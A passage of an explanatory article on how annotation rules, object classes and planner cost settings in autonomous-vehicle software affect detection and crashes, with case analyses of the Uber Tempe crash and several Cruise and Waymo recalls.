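Chan and colleagues relabelled KITTI MoSeg three times to measure the effect of better labels. The dataset contains 1,449 frames drawn from KITTI, and they treated cars and vans as one class.

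| Version | What the annotator did | Boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 7,459 |
| Deletions only | Removed boxes around nothing, around fully hidden vehicles, and duplicates | 6,829 |
| Strict rules | Boxed visible parts, at least 15 pixels wide and high, if more than 20% of one side showed | 7,756 |
| Full relabelling | Boxed the visible part of every vehicle a person could identify | 9,530 |

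They trained three detectors on each of the four versions and tested every trained model on all four. The score was average precision at an overlap of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Chan and colleagues report a gain of up to 9% from better labels. This matches the result for the detector YOLOv5, whose score on the full relabelling rose from 0.753 when trained on the original labels to 0.844 when trained on the new ones. The 0.753 may be a misprint, because two differently trained YOLOv5 models share three of their four scores. But the other two detectors also improved, Faster R-CNN from 0.809 to 0.853 and DETR from 0.646 to 0.755.

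Some of the gain probably came from having more training boxes, since the full relabelling has 40% more than the original. The annotator also belonged to the research team, and the models may have learned that person's labelling habits, which would raise their scores against the test labels. Just deleting the false boxes from the training data didn't reliably help. On the same test, it lowered Faster R-CNN's score to 0.796 and DETR's to 0.607.

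The test labels mattered as much as the training labels. Here are four of the scores for Faster R-CNN:

| Training labels | Tested on original labels | Tested on full relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.802 | 0.809 |
| Full relabelling | 0.780 | 0.853 |

A team that had only the original test labels would have picked the wrong model. The model trained on the full relabelling had learned to detect small and partly hidden vehicles, but these correct detections count as false alarms where the original test labels have no box.

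False boxes in the test data distort the score in another way, because the scorer counts each one as a vehicle that the detector missed. When Chan and colleagues deleted these boxes, about 13% of the total, from the test labels, the score of the same Faster R-CNN model trained on the original labels rose from 0.802 to 0.882. With them included, even a detector that found every real vehicle would appear to find only about 87% of them. Chan and colleagues warn that the higher score could falsely suggest better performance on the road.

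Labelling errors that are consistent across the training and test sets may not show up in the test score, as with errors inside an ignore region. If the same team labels both sets and misses every crouching pedestrian, a model that detects those pedestrians would score lower than one that doesn't.

### Children, skin tone and wheelchairs

A model can do badly on people who rarely appear in its training data, even if every label is correct. Researchers have tested this by sorting labelled pedestrians into groups and comparing how well detectors find each group.

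The early result that drew the most attention concerned skin tone. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, had people sort pedestrians in BDD100K, a large US driving dataset, into lighter and darker skin tones. The training images had about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned pedestrians, and average precision was 4 to 10% lower for darker-skinned ones. But the validation set had only 100 darker-skinned pedestrians. Wilson and colleagues calculated that their score for this group could be off by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that they would need about 4,000 darker-skinned pedestrians to confirm a gap of 0.05.

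Later work has not clearly confirmed the gap. Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors on four datasets. The first version of their paper, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, reported that the detectors missed darker-skinned pedestrians 7.52 percentage points more often than lighter-skinned ones. In a later version, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the average gap is 0.44 points in the other direction and is not statistically significant. Three of the eight detectors missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often, by 2 to 4 points.

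This leaves the question open, because Li and colleagues used a different measure from Wilson and colleagues and took their skin-tone labels from the same 2019 project. But people should no longer cite the 7.52 points, and the old title is now misleading.

The result for children has held up much better. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already found that detectors did clearly worse on children. Both versions of the paper by Li and colleagues put the gap at about 20 points. These are the miss rates from the later version:

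| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% |
| Average of all eight | 23.8% | 43.9% |

The gap between miss rates for children and adults was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset, even though the datasets contained only 591 labelled children, compared with 19,524 adults. It remains in better detectors. Faster R-CNN missed far fewer people than PRNet but still missed children five times as often as adults.

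Li and colleagues suggest size as a cause, since children have smaller boxes and so do the pedestrians that detectors miss. A shortage of training examples of children could be another. Comparing children with adults whose boxes are equally tall would help to separate the two. More images of children could fix a shortage of examples, but distant children would still appear small.

Women were about as easy to detect as men by day, but at night the detectors missed them 3.4 points more often.

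Posture also affects detection. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors, including recent YOLOv12 models, on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The detectors were more likely to miss people seen from the side, which is the usual view of someone crossing in front of a car. They also did worse on people with their legs together. The test itself needed labelling rules. Under one of them, a program counted legs as apart if either knee was bent by more than 12 degrees.

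The newest evidence on wheelchair users is more encouraging. In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) labelled over 28,000 images of people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes, and trained seven detectors on them. YOLOX had an average precision of 72.2 out of 100 on people propelling their own wheelchairs, 44.1 on pedestrians without aids and 8.8 on cane users. In *Comparison of Deep Object Detectors on a New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset*, Sharma, Hade and Tian (2024) found that all five of their detectors scored highest on a class for people with visible disabilities, perhaps because wheelchairs and other aids have regular shapes.

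The low score for cane users is less alarming than it looks because detectors often confused them with pedestrians who had no aid. This mistake lowers the score, but the car still detects a person.

Neither dataset represents ordinary driving. Liu and colleagues filmed student volunteers with three wheelchairs in one car park, using a camera on a 4-metre pole, and Sharma and colleagues collected pictures mainly from the internet. Still, the results suggest that wheelchair users aren't inherently hard to detect once a dataset has enough labelled examples, which makes the decision to drop them from the nuScenes detection task look more harmful. Liu and colleagues list nuScenes as a dataset without mobility aids, although its annotators did label wheelchairs.

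All of these studies used public detectors on camera images, so their results are weaker evidence about a robotaxi that also has lidar and captures each person in many frames.

### Labels made by another model

Hand labelling is too slow and expensive for the amount of driving that companies record, so they also use models to label data. Motional, the company behind nuScenes, described its method in Motional's *Technically Speaking* (2021):

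1. Annotators label a small dataset by hand.
2. Engineers train a large "offline" model on it. This model runs in a data centre, so it can be much bigger and slower than anything in a car.
3. The offline model goes through recorded drives and marks the objects. It can use later frames as well as earlier ones. If the car sees only the back of a truck, for example, the model can get the truck's length from the moment when the car overtakes it.
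4. Engineers use these marks as labels to train the smaller model that runs in the car.

Motional used an offline model to label all of nuPlan automatically. The dataset has 1,800 hours of driving, over 300 times as much as nuScenes. Motional says the model's labels approach the accuracy of human labels, but gives no figures.

The offline model learns its conventions from the hand-labelled data. If annotators left side mirrors out of the boxes, the automatic boxes will leave them out too. If nobody labelled wheelchairs, 1,800 hours of recordings can contain hundreds of wheelchair users and still have no label for them. The onboard model then learns from the automatic labels, and its developers may never have seen the rules the original annotators followed.

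Automatic labelling can repair random errors and make consistent ones worse. In the earlier example, the team missed 5% of pedestrians at random, and the resulting model gave all pedestrians a score of about 0.95. If an offline model like this labels everything that scores above 0.5, it will label nearly every pedestrian, including the kinds that annotators sometimes missed. But if annotators boxed only 40% of crouching people, the offline model will give crouching people a score of about 0.4. The threshold will then remove them all, and the onboard model will train on data in which no crouching person has a label. In practice, scores vary from person to person, so some crouching people may still be labelled, but the threshold tends to reduce their share.

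Labelling with hindsight also means choosing whether to label hidden objects. When a pedestrian walks behind a tree and reappears, Motional's offline model can infer that the person was there all along. Motional uses such cases, where the offline and onboard models disagree, as training data. An onboard model that remembers earlier frames can learn from them to keep track of hidden people. But a model that processes one frame at a time gets an image of a tree labelled "pedestrian", which may teach it to brake for trees. The nuScenes team made nearly the opposite choice and discarded boxes with no lidar or radar points.

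Human review of automatic labels helps only if the reviewers are willing to disagree with them. One expert interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues described annotators who trusted the tool too much and simply approved its output.

### Training on driving itself

Some developers train a car end to end, which means that one model takes in sensor data and puts out a path to drive. In the simplest version, the recorded path of a human driver is the correct answer, so nobody has to draw boxes. This removes many labelling decisions, but developers still have to make others. A typical training loss looks roughly like this:

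L = Σᵢ wᵢ · d(path from the model, path of the driver) + λ · L_aux

The subscript i indexes the recorded clips, wᵢ is the weight of clip i, d measures the distance between the two paths, and L_aux is the loss on any extra tasks.

**Clip selection** determines how much each kind of situation counts in training. If 1 hour in every 1,000 hours of recordings shows drivers giving way to people crossing away from a crosswalk, that footage makes up 0.1% of the training. If developers show it to the model 50 times as often as the rest, it makes up nearly 5%. Developers usually need labels to find such clips. Motional describes searching its recordings for thousands of scenes with jaywalkers, and such a search will only find people whom the labelling model recognised as pedestrians.

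Developers also filter out bad driving, which requires them to define it. A rule that removes every clip with braking above 4 metres per second squared would get rid of inattentive drivers. It would also remove emergency stops for children who ran into the road, so the model would have no examples of how to respond.

**Auxiliary labels** require a class list again. A recorded path shows that the driver slowed down but not why, and if a pedestrian and a red light were both ahead, the model may connect the braking with the wrong one. Developers can also train the model to mark objects or lanes, with a weight λ setting how much these tasks count. The object boxes need annotation rules, ignore regions and minimum sizes like any others. Setting λ to zero removes those decisions, but testers then have no list of objects to check and must infer from the driving whether the car detected a wheelchair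 user.

Finally, developers may let the model practise in a simulator, where it learns from a reward instead of the human driver's path. The reward might add points for progress and subtract them for collisions and harsh braking. The simulator needs the positions of other road users to detect a collision, and a simulation built from recorded drives usually gets them from labels. If the labelling model missed a person in the recording, the simulated car can drive through that person without losing points.

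## How object classes shape tracking, prediction and braking

Prediction software uses an object's class to predict how the object will move. It typically predicts that a vehicle will follow its lane and that a traffic cone will stay put. If the class is wrong, the predicted motion can be wrong even when the object's position is exactly right.

Suppose a person pushing a bicycle is 7 metres to the left of a car's path and walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second. In 5 seconds, the car will reach the point where their paths cross.

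| Class given to the person | Assumed motion | Predicted distance from the car's path after 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Continues along its own lane | 7 m |
| Unknown object | Stays where it is | 7 m |
| Pedestrian | Keeps walking at the same velocity | 0 m |

Only the last prediction gives the car a reason to brake. It comes from the simplest motion model for a walking person:

x(t + τ) = x(t) + v · τ

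Here x(t) is the person's position now, v is their velocity and τ is how far ahead the software looks. To measure the velocity of someone crossing in front of the car, tracking software mostly has to compare their positions at two moments. If it deletes the earlier positions, it has no value for v. If it then fills in zero, it will predict that a walking person will stand still.

The speed below which a system treats an object as stationary is also a design choice. *ROCAS* (2024) describes a method for tracing simulated crashes to their causes, tested partly on Apollo, an open-source driving system. In one crash, Apollo predicted that a moving car would stay where it was. The car was travelling at 0.98 metres per second, just below Apollo's 0.99 threshold for treating an object as stationary.

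The detector also has to assign the right class early enough for the car to stop. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) propose a test for this in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, using stop signs. The detector's confidence has to pass a threshold while the sign is still further away than the car's stopping distance. At 30 mph with a reaction time of one second, they put that distance at about 26 m on dry asphalt and 51 m on wet. A car that first recognises the sign at 40 m can therefore stop in time on a dry road but not on a wet one. A moving person is harder to handle than a sign, because the car also has to predict the person's movement correctly before it reaches that distance.

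### Tempe, second by second

The Uber crash in Tempe on 18 March 2018 shows the effects these assumptions can have, because investigators could reconstruct what the software computed at each moment. The test car, a modified Volvo, was driving in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph, and the woman with the bicycle was crossing from the left. The sequence below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

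| Seconds before impact | Class | Stored track | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | Begins, with an estimated speed | None, and outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | None, because the software treats her as a new object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Dropped | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Kept | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Dropped at every switch | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
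| 2.6 | Bicycle | Dropped | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Kept | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Dropped | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Dropped | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The car detected the woman early enough, when she was about 107 m away, and its sensors continued to pick her up until the crash. But each time the software changed her class, it ignored her previous positions, so it had no estimate of her speed and predicted that she would stay where she was.

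When the class stayed the same, the software could use her tracking history again, but its prediction was still wrong. It applied the usual goal for a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that she would continue in the left lane. Both predictions placed her outside the car's path.

At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around her on the right as though she were stationary, but she was walking in that direction. By 1.2 seconds, the bicycle's predicted position was fully in the car's path and there was no longer room to steer around it.

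The software now classed the situation as an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as any situation that needed braking beyond its cap of 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The software responded to emergencies by holding back the brakes for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. This gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and look for another path, and gave the human operator time to take over. The operator got no alert when the delay began.

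The car covered nearly all of the remaining 20-odd metres during that second. By then, the hardest braking that Uber permitted could no longer prevent a collision. The design did not allow hard braking merely to soften an impact, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

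### Which decisions mattered

The speeds in the NTSB's log allow a rough estimate of what different decisions would have changed, ignoring any delay in the brakes:

| What changes | Approximate result |
|---|---|
| No one-second delay, and the car may brake to soften an impact, within Uber's other limits | Impact at 35 mph |
| The same, but braking may build up four times as fast | Impact at 25 mph |
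| The software predicts the woman's path correctly 2.5 seconds before impact, with all of Uber's original limits | The car stops about 5 m short |

Removing the braking delay alone would have achieved little. At the permitted rate of build-up, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach their permitted maximum, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. If the system had made a correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact, the situation would not have counted as an emergency, and the car could have stopped within Uber's limits for ordinary driving. The handling of classes therefore contributed more to the crash than the suppression of braking did, though the braking rules removed the last chance to reduce the woman's injuries.

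One of the two decisions that led to the wrong predictions was to discard an object's history whenever its class changed. There may have been a sensible reason for this, since a sudden change of class can mean that the tracker has jumped from one object to another, such as from a pedestrian to the van behind them. The NTSB describes the rule but gives no reason for it.

The other choice was to leave out any goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers, and the company trained them for this on a closed course with motorised dummies. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The NTSB's account does not establish whether the engineers rejected such a goal or never thought of it, so it is unknown whether any record of the choice existed.

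The missing goal does not by itself explain why the software never classed the woman as a pedestrian. The NTSB's explanations are inconsistent. In one passage it attributes this to her crossing where there was no crosswalk. Elsewhere it describes software that could recognise pedestrians even where it had no goal for them, which fits better with a design that assigned the class first and then used it to set the goal. The cause may lie in Uber's training data or labels, but the NTSB's description of the perception software starts with its four classes and discloses neither.

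Action suppression is the best explained of these decisions. Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car swerve or brake violently when it didn't need to. This is a real danger. IEEE Spectrum reports that NHTSA wrote to Tesla in 2022 about 758 complaints of "phantom braking", in which a car brakes for no apparent reason. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, later had to update its perception, prediction and planning software because its cars braked unexpectedly in front of vehicles that were following closely.

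### What the NTSB blamed

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. She was streaming a video, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her last such glance began 6 seconds before the impact and lasted about 5 seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

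The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It traced all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture. It then listed the woman's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's weak oversight of testing.

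The NTSB's statement of probable cause doesn't separately list the software's treatment of object classes. The NTSB reasoned that a system under development will contain errors, and that what matters is how the company protects people from them. This reasoning is fair for a test car with a person behind the wheel, but less useful for a robotaxi with no one in the driver's seat to catch the same errors.

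Even in Tempe, the operator was the last safeguard partly because Uber had removed others. Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one in the autumn of 2017. It also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking when its driving system was active, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes were not designed to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. When Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system on, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her path and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but the British firm Thatcham Research also re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

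Uber reversed most of the decisions before it resumed testing in December 2018. The updated software kept an object's history when its class changed, could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block, and no longer suppressed braking. It could also brake hard to reduce the force of an impact. In Uber's simulation, a version from September 2018 classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it.

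We can't tell from that result which change made the difference, because the newer version also classified her correctly. Uber reported no rise in false alarms after it removed the suppression, but by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph. The same software might well produce more false alarms at 45 mph.

### The bus that bends

Cruise's software modelled an articulated bus as two sections with a flexible joint between them, rather than as a plain box. It predicted a path for the front section and assumed that the rear would follow, which is a good description of how such a bus moves.

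On 23 March 2023, an articulated bus in San Francisco pulled out from a stop in front of a driverless Cruise car. As the bus moved into the lane, its rear section blocked the car's view of the front section. Then the bus slowed. The software kept predicting that the hidden front section was moving forward and would pull the rear with it, even though the rear was visibly slowing. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph, without injuring anyone. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* calls the bus's behaviour "reasonable and predictable".

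A cruder class would probably have worked better here. If the software had treated the visible part as an ordinary vehicle, that part's deceleration would have been reason enough to brake. The more detailed model was useful only when the car's sensors could detect both sections or the software could handle cases where they couldn't.

Cruise updated the software on all its vehicles two days later. It also filed a recall, the legal notice in which a manufacturer reports a safety defect and its remedy to NHTSA. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) of 3 April, Cruise traced the fault to a software release of 12 January, ten weeks before the crash. The company evidently kept records good enough to link the behaviour to a particular version. The assumption is now public, but Cruise has not disclosed any earlier record of it, or whether anyone had written down what the car should do when the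 front of a bus disappears from view.

### The pickup towed backwards

On 11 December 2023, two Waymo robotaxis hit the same pickup in Phoenix. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards along the shared centre turning lane, and the pickup hung out at an angle into the next lane. The first Waymo car came up from behind in that lane, and its front left corner touched the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car also hit the pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and nobody was hurt.

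The pickup didn't follow roughly in line behind the tow truck, as most towed vehicles do, or move in the direction it faced, as most pickups do. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) explains that the company's software could mispredict the motion of a towed vehicle that stays at an angle and doesn't track behind the towing vehicle. The report doesn't specify which path the software predicted. The software may have predicted that the pickup would swing into line behind the tow truck or that it would drive off on its own, and these two mistakes would need different fixes.

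Waymo has not disclosed the assumption. It described the circumstances that led to the error but wrote "NR", for "not reported", in the form's section on the cause. Cruise also wrote "NR" there in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) on the bus crash, but it explained the faulty reasoning under another heading. Waymo's engineers must have learned enough about the error to write a fix, which the company installed on all 444 affected vehicles between 20 December and 12 January.

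The second collision also shows that robotaxis can share a mistake about motion. Both cars were running software with the same flaw, so the first collision did nothing to make the second less likely. Two human drivers would probably have judged this odd sight differently from each other.

### The collision that Cruise's software misread

The software can also classify events. After a collision, Cruise's cars either stayed where they were or pulled over out of traffic. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* of 2 November 2023, the response depended on factors such as who was involved, whether the impact was at the front or the side, and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over. Pulling over makes sense after a scrape with another vehicle, since a stationary robotaxi can block the road for a long time, but it is dangerous if somebody may be under the car.

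On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal had to stop for oncoming traffic in the lane next to a Cruise robotaxi. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes of what followed. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports Exponent's finding that the robotaxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan.

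That was true only up to a point. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, used Exponent's report to assemble a timeline:

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan are consistent with a collision, but the software doesn't consider that they might collide |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The software drops her track and afterwards classifies her only intermittently |
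| −0.78 | She enters the car's lane, about 6.5 m ahead |
| −0.25 | The car sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

The car could have avoided her completely if it had begun to brake at −0.78 seconds. When it did brake, the software had detected only that something was in the road ahead, not that it was a pedestrian, and was designed to assume that such an obstacle might be a vulnerable road user. This rule was safer than Uber's, which disregarded unknown objects unless they were directly in the way, but it took effect too late to prevent the impact.

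The next classification did the most harm, because the software treated a frontal collision with a pedestrian as a side impact. The car should have stayed where it was, but it pulled over, dragging the woman about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. Koopman points out that the car's own body had blocked much of the lidar's view of her just before the impact, so the software had poor information about where she was.

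Exponent also found that the car's estimate of its own location was wrong. The car didn't register that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software detected her legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

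The dragging, which resulted from an earlier misreading, could have been much worse. Luu's *cruise report*, a set of notes on a law firm's investigation for Cruise, records that the car's programming allowed it to travel up to 100 feet (30 m) to find a place to stop. It stopped early because one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg and the software mistook the difference in wheel speeds for a failed sensor.

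People at Cruise argued that nobody could reasonably have expected the car to follow a pedestrian through such a sequence, and one called it an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved when they saw the Nissan hit someone a few feet away. The argument about what happened after the impact is easier to settle, because Exponent itself wrote that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking. Remote staff connected to the car within 5 seconds, but by then it was already moving. A rule requiring the car to wait for them after any collision would have prevented the dragging, however the software had classified the impact.

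Cruise's remedy was to update the part of its software that detects collisions and chooses the response. It said the updated car would have stayed still. It estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The filing covers what the car does after a collision, but omits the dropped track and the failure to foresee that the Nissan would hit the woman.

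NHTSA had opened a broader investigation into whether Cruise's cars were taking enough care around pedestrians. In its *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency counts 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, five of which ended in a collision. It closed the investigation because of the recall and because Cruise had stopped operating.

Cruise listed the factors behind the pullover but has not disclosed the exact rules, such as the combination of impact and severity that sends a car to the kerb. The evidence that written information exists is firmer than usual here, because Exponent analysed the software in detail and Cruise released Exponent's report with heavy redactions. Koopman notes that even the direction in which the woman was moving when the Nissan hit her is redacted.

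### How often perception or prediction is at fault

All of these crashes involved a wrong prediction, but they are a poor sample of robotaxi crashes because they became known in detail after software had failed in a way that needed explaining. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* looks at six months of crashes and finds 41 in which a human driver or Waymo's software made a mistake. Software flaws arguably contributed to only a handful of these. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from an American road safety institute funded by insurers, puts Waymo's crash rate per mile 68% below that of human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police.

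These figures measure how often the software contributes to a crash, but not how the blame divides between perception, prediction and planning. Reports of disengagements, in which a test car's driving system hands over to its driver or the driver takes control, should be a larger source of evidence because they include mistakes that didn't end in a crash. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) sorts the causes of disengagements reported in 2022 and 2023 into categories that include perception, prediction and planning. But companies had given distinct descriptions in only 4% of the reports, and the researchers caution that their categories mostly describe what the system failed to do rather than the root cause. Human drivers also started 86% of the disengagements, some purely as a precaution.

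Even with better descriptions, it would be hard to decide which category each failure belongs in. The Tempe crash could count as a perception failure, because the software never recognised the woman as a pedestrian. It could equally count as a prediction failure, because the software discarded her tracking history and had no goal for someone crossing there, or as a planning failure, because the car withheld braking. Cruise classified the bus crash as a prediction failure, although it began when one part of the bus blocked the sensors' view of another. Anyone who publishes a percentage for each category has had to write rules for such cases, much as annotators must decide whether a person pushing a bicycle is one object or two.

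## Damage scores and rule priorities

A car can detect an object, classify it and predict its motion correctly, and still drive into it. Planning software also needs a value for how bad a collision with the object would be. People set that value or choose how the software calculates it.

In a common design, the planner generates many candidate paths, gives each one a cost and picks the cheapest. In simplified form, the cost of a path is

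J = Σₖ pₖ · Dₖ + a · T + b · C + Σᵣ wᵣ · Vᵣ

The first sum runs over the objects the perception system has reported. For each object k, pₖ is the probability that the car touches it on this path, and Dₖ is the expected damage if it does. T is the delay, C is the discomfort from braking and swerving, and Vᵣ is how badly the path breaks traffic rule r. The weights a, b and wᵣ convert the terms into one unit so the software can add them. Whoever sets the weights decides, for example, how many seconds of delay are worth a small chance of scraping a bin.

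If the perception system misses an object, the object adds nothing to the sum, and the planner treats a path through it as clear. If the system detects the object but the object's damage value or a weight is wrong, the planner can still choose a bad path, and more accurate detection won't fix that.

### A pole scored as harmless

Waymo's real weights are not public, and neither is the form of its cost function, so all the numbers in this example are invented. A robotaxi is pulling over in an alley to pick up a passenger, and a utility pole stands in the spot where it would like to stop. The planner compares three paths:

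| Path | Chance of contact | Delay | Discomfort | Rule-breaking | Total if damage is 1,000 | Total if damage is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight into the spot, through the pole | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 950 | 1.9 |
| Around the pole, stopping beyond it | 0.01 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 16 | 6.0 |
| Stopping in the middle of the alley | 0 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 21 | 21 |

With a damage value of 1,000, the car goes around the pole. With a value of 2, which might suit an empty plastic bag, it drives into the pole. The two paths have equal scores when 0.95 · D = 0.01 · D + 6, where D is the damage value, so the car drives into the pole when D is below about 6.4.

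If the software put the probability of contact at 100%, the penalty for the first path would rise only from 1.9 to 2.0. An engineer who checked the detection log would find a pole correctly located and classified.

Low damage values are useful for preventing phantom braking for bags and drifting leaves. Developers can set a value for each class by hand, have the software estimate it from an object's size and shape, or train a model on labels such as "rigid" and "soft". In the last case, the damage value depends on annotation rules, just as an object's class does.

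Some planners rank rules instead of weighting them. Under a strict ranking, the planner compares paths on the top rule and uses the next rule only to break ties. If "keep clear of other vehicles" ranks above "stay out of closed lanes", the planner will enter a closed lane to gain even slightly more room beside a truck. Weighting avoids this because a serious breach can outweigh a small risk, but the result then depends on the weights chosen.

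### The utility pole in Phoenix

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo robotaxi was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. The crash damaged the car but hurt nobody. In Waymo's account, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision could happen only if four conditions all held:

1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface.
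2. The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
3. The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over near it.
4. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have reacted to and avoided.

The low damage score suggests that the perception system gave the object too little weight. It can't score an object it hasn't detected, so it must have registered something at that spot. The filing doesn't give the object's class, though, and Waymo again marked the cause as "not reported".

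Koopman, who compiled the timeline of the Cruise crash, believes that the software correctly recognised a utility pole and that a setting marked such poles as acceptable to hit. If so, the error applied to every utility pole. This is the simplest explanation, but Koopman acknowledges that it is speculation. The software may instead have given this one pole a low damage score because it mistook the pole for something softer, in which case recognition also failed.

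Koopman also asks how a low damage score for a utility pole could have gone undetected through peer review, simulation and road testing until a crash. Waymo doesn't explain this in its filing, but the other three conditions may be part of the reason. Most utility poles stand behind a kerb. Where the map has a hard edge there, the planner doesn't need the damage score to rule out a path through the pole, so cars could pass thousands of poles in testing without revealing the error. Koopman suspects that even in this alley, a car driving down the middle would have been fine.

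Road testing would have exposed the error only if a vehicle had pulled over where a pole stood on open tarmac with nothing beside it. If the software stores one score per class, reviewers could have found the error with much less effort by reading the list of scores.

By 6 June, Waymo had made two changes to all 672 affected vehicles. New software improved the response to poles and similar permanent objects, and a new map added hard road edges between these objects and the driveable surface. Waymo has not disclosed whether it raised the damage score or added a separate rule for poles. The map change does not help with a newly erected pole until somebody maps it.

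Koopman regards the map change as a workaround, because the alley's surface is driveable up to the pole. But Waymo said the update was meant to ensure that the map met "Waymo specifications" near poles. This suggests that, at least by the time of the fix, Waymo had a written requirement that the map of this alley did not meet. The filing mentions no such requirement for damage scores. Waymo may have one, so the choice of score counts as undisclosed.

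### Gates and chains

Eight days before the pole collision, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo that covered collisions with other stationary objects. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists seven collisions with gates or chains between December 2022 and April 2024. Waymo later told the agency about nine more, the last on 11 December 2024. None of the 16 collisions caused an injury.

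Waymo attributed the collisions to how its software detected the object "or" how it responded to the detection, which rules out very little. The filing also doesn't separate the two kinds of barrier, though they present different problems.

A chain is hard to detect because it is thin. With the 32-beam lidar on the nuScenes cars, neighbouring beams are about 23 cm apart vertically at 10 m, so a chain across a driveway can hang between two of them. A denser lidar narrows the gaps, but a chain will still return few points, and a filter that removes small clusters as noise may discard them.

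A closed gate is much larger than the pole, so the software is less likely to miss it. The software could detect the gate but predict that it will open in time, or rely on a map that shows a road running through it. It could also give the gate a low damage score, as with the pole. Waymo has not said whether any of this happened.

There is better evidence that Waymo had records of the problem. It told NHTSA that its internal safety processes had already identified chains and gates as an area for improvement, and that software updates were in progress when the investigation began. Some analysis therefore probably exists, though outsiders can't see it.

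The remedy was a software release that Waymo began installing on 7 November 2024 and had on all its cars by 26 December. Waymo says the release "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions. The last of the 16 collisions happened during the rollout, and the filing doesn't specify which software version that car was running.

### Water that the car had detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of 40 mph road in San Antonio (TTNews, *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident*). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says the car detected "potentially untraversable" water, slowed down and kept going. The defect was that on faster roads its cars might slow for such water but not stop.

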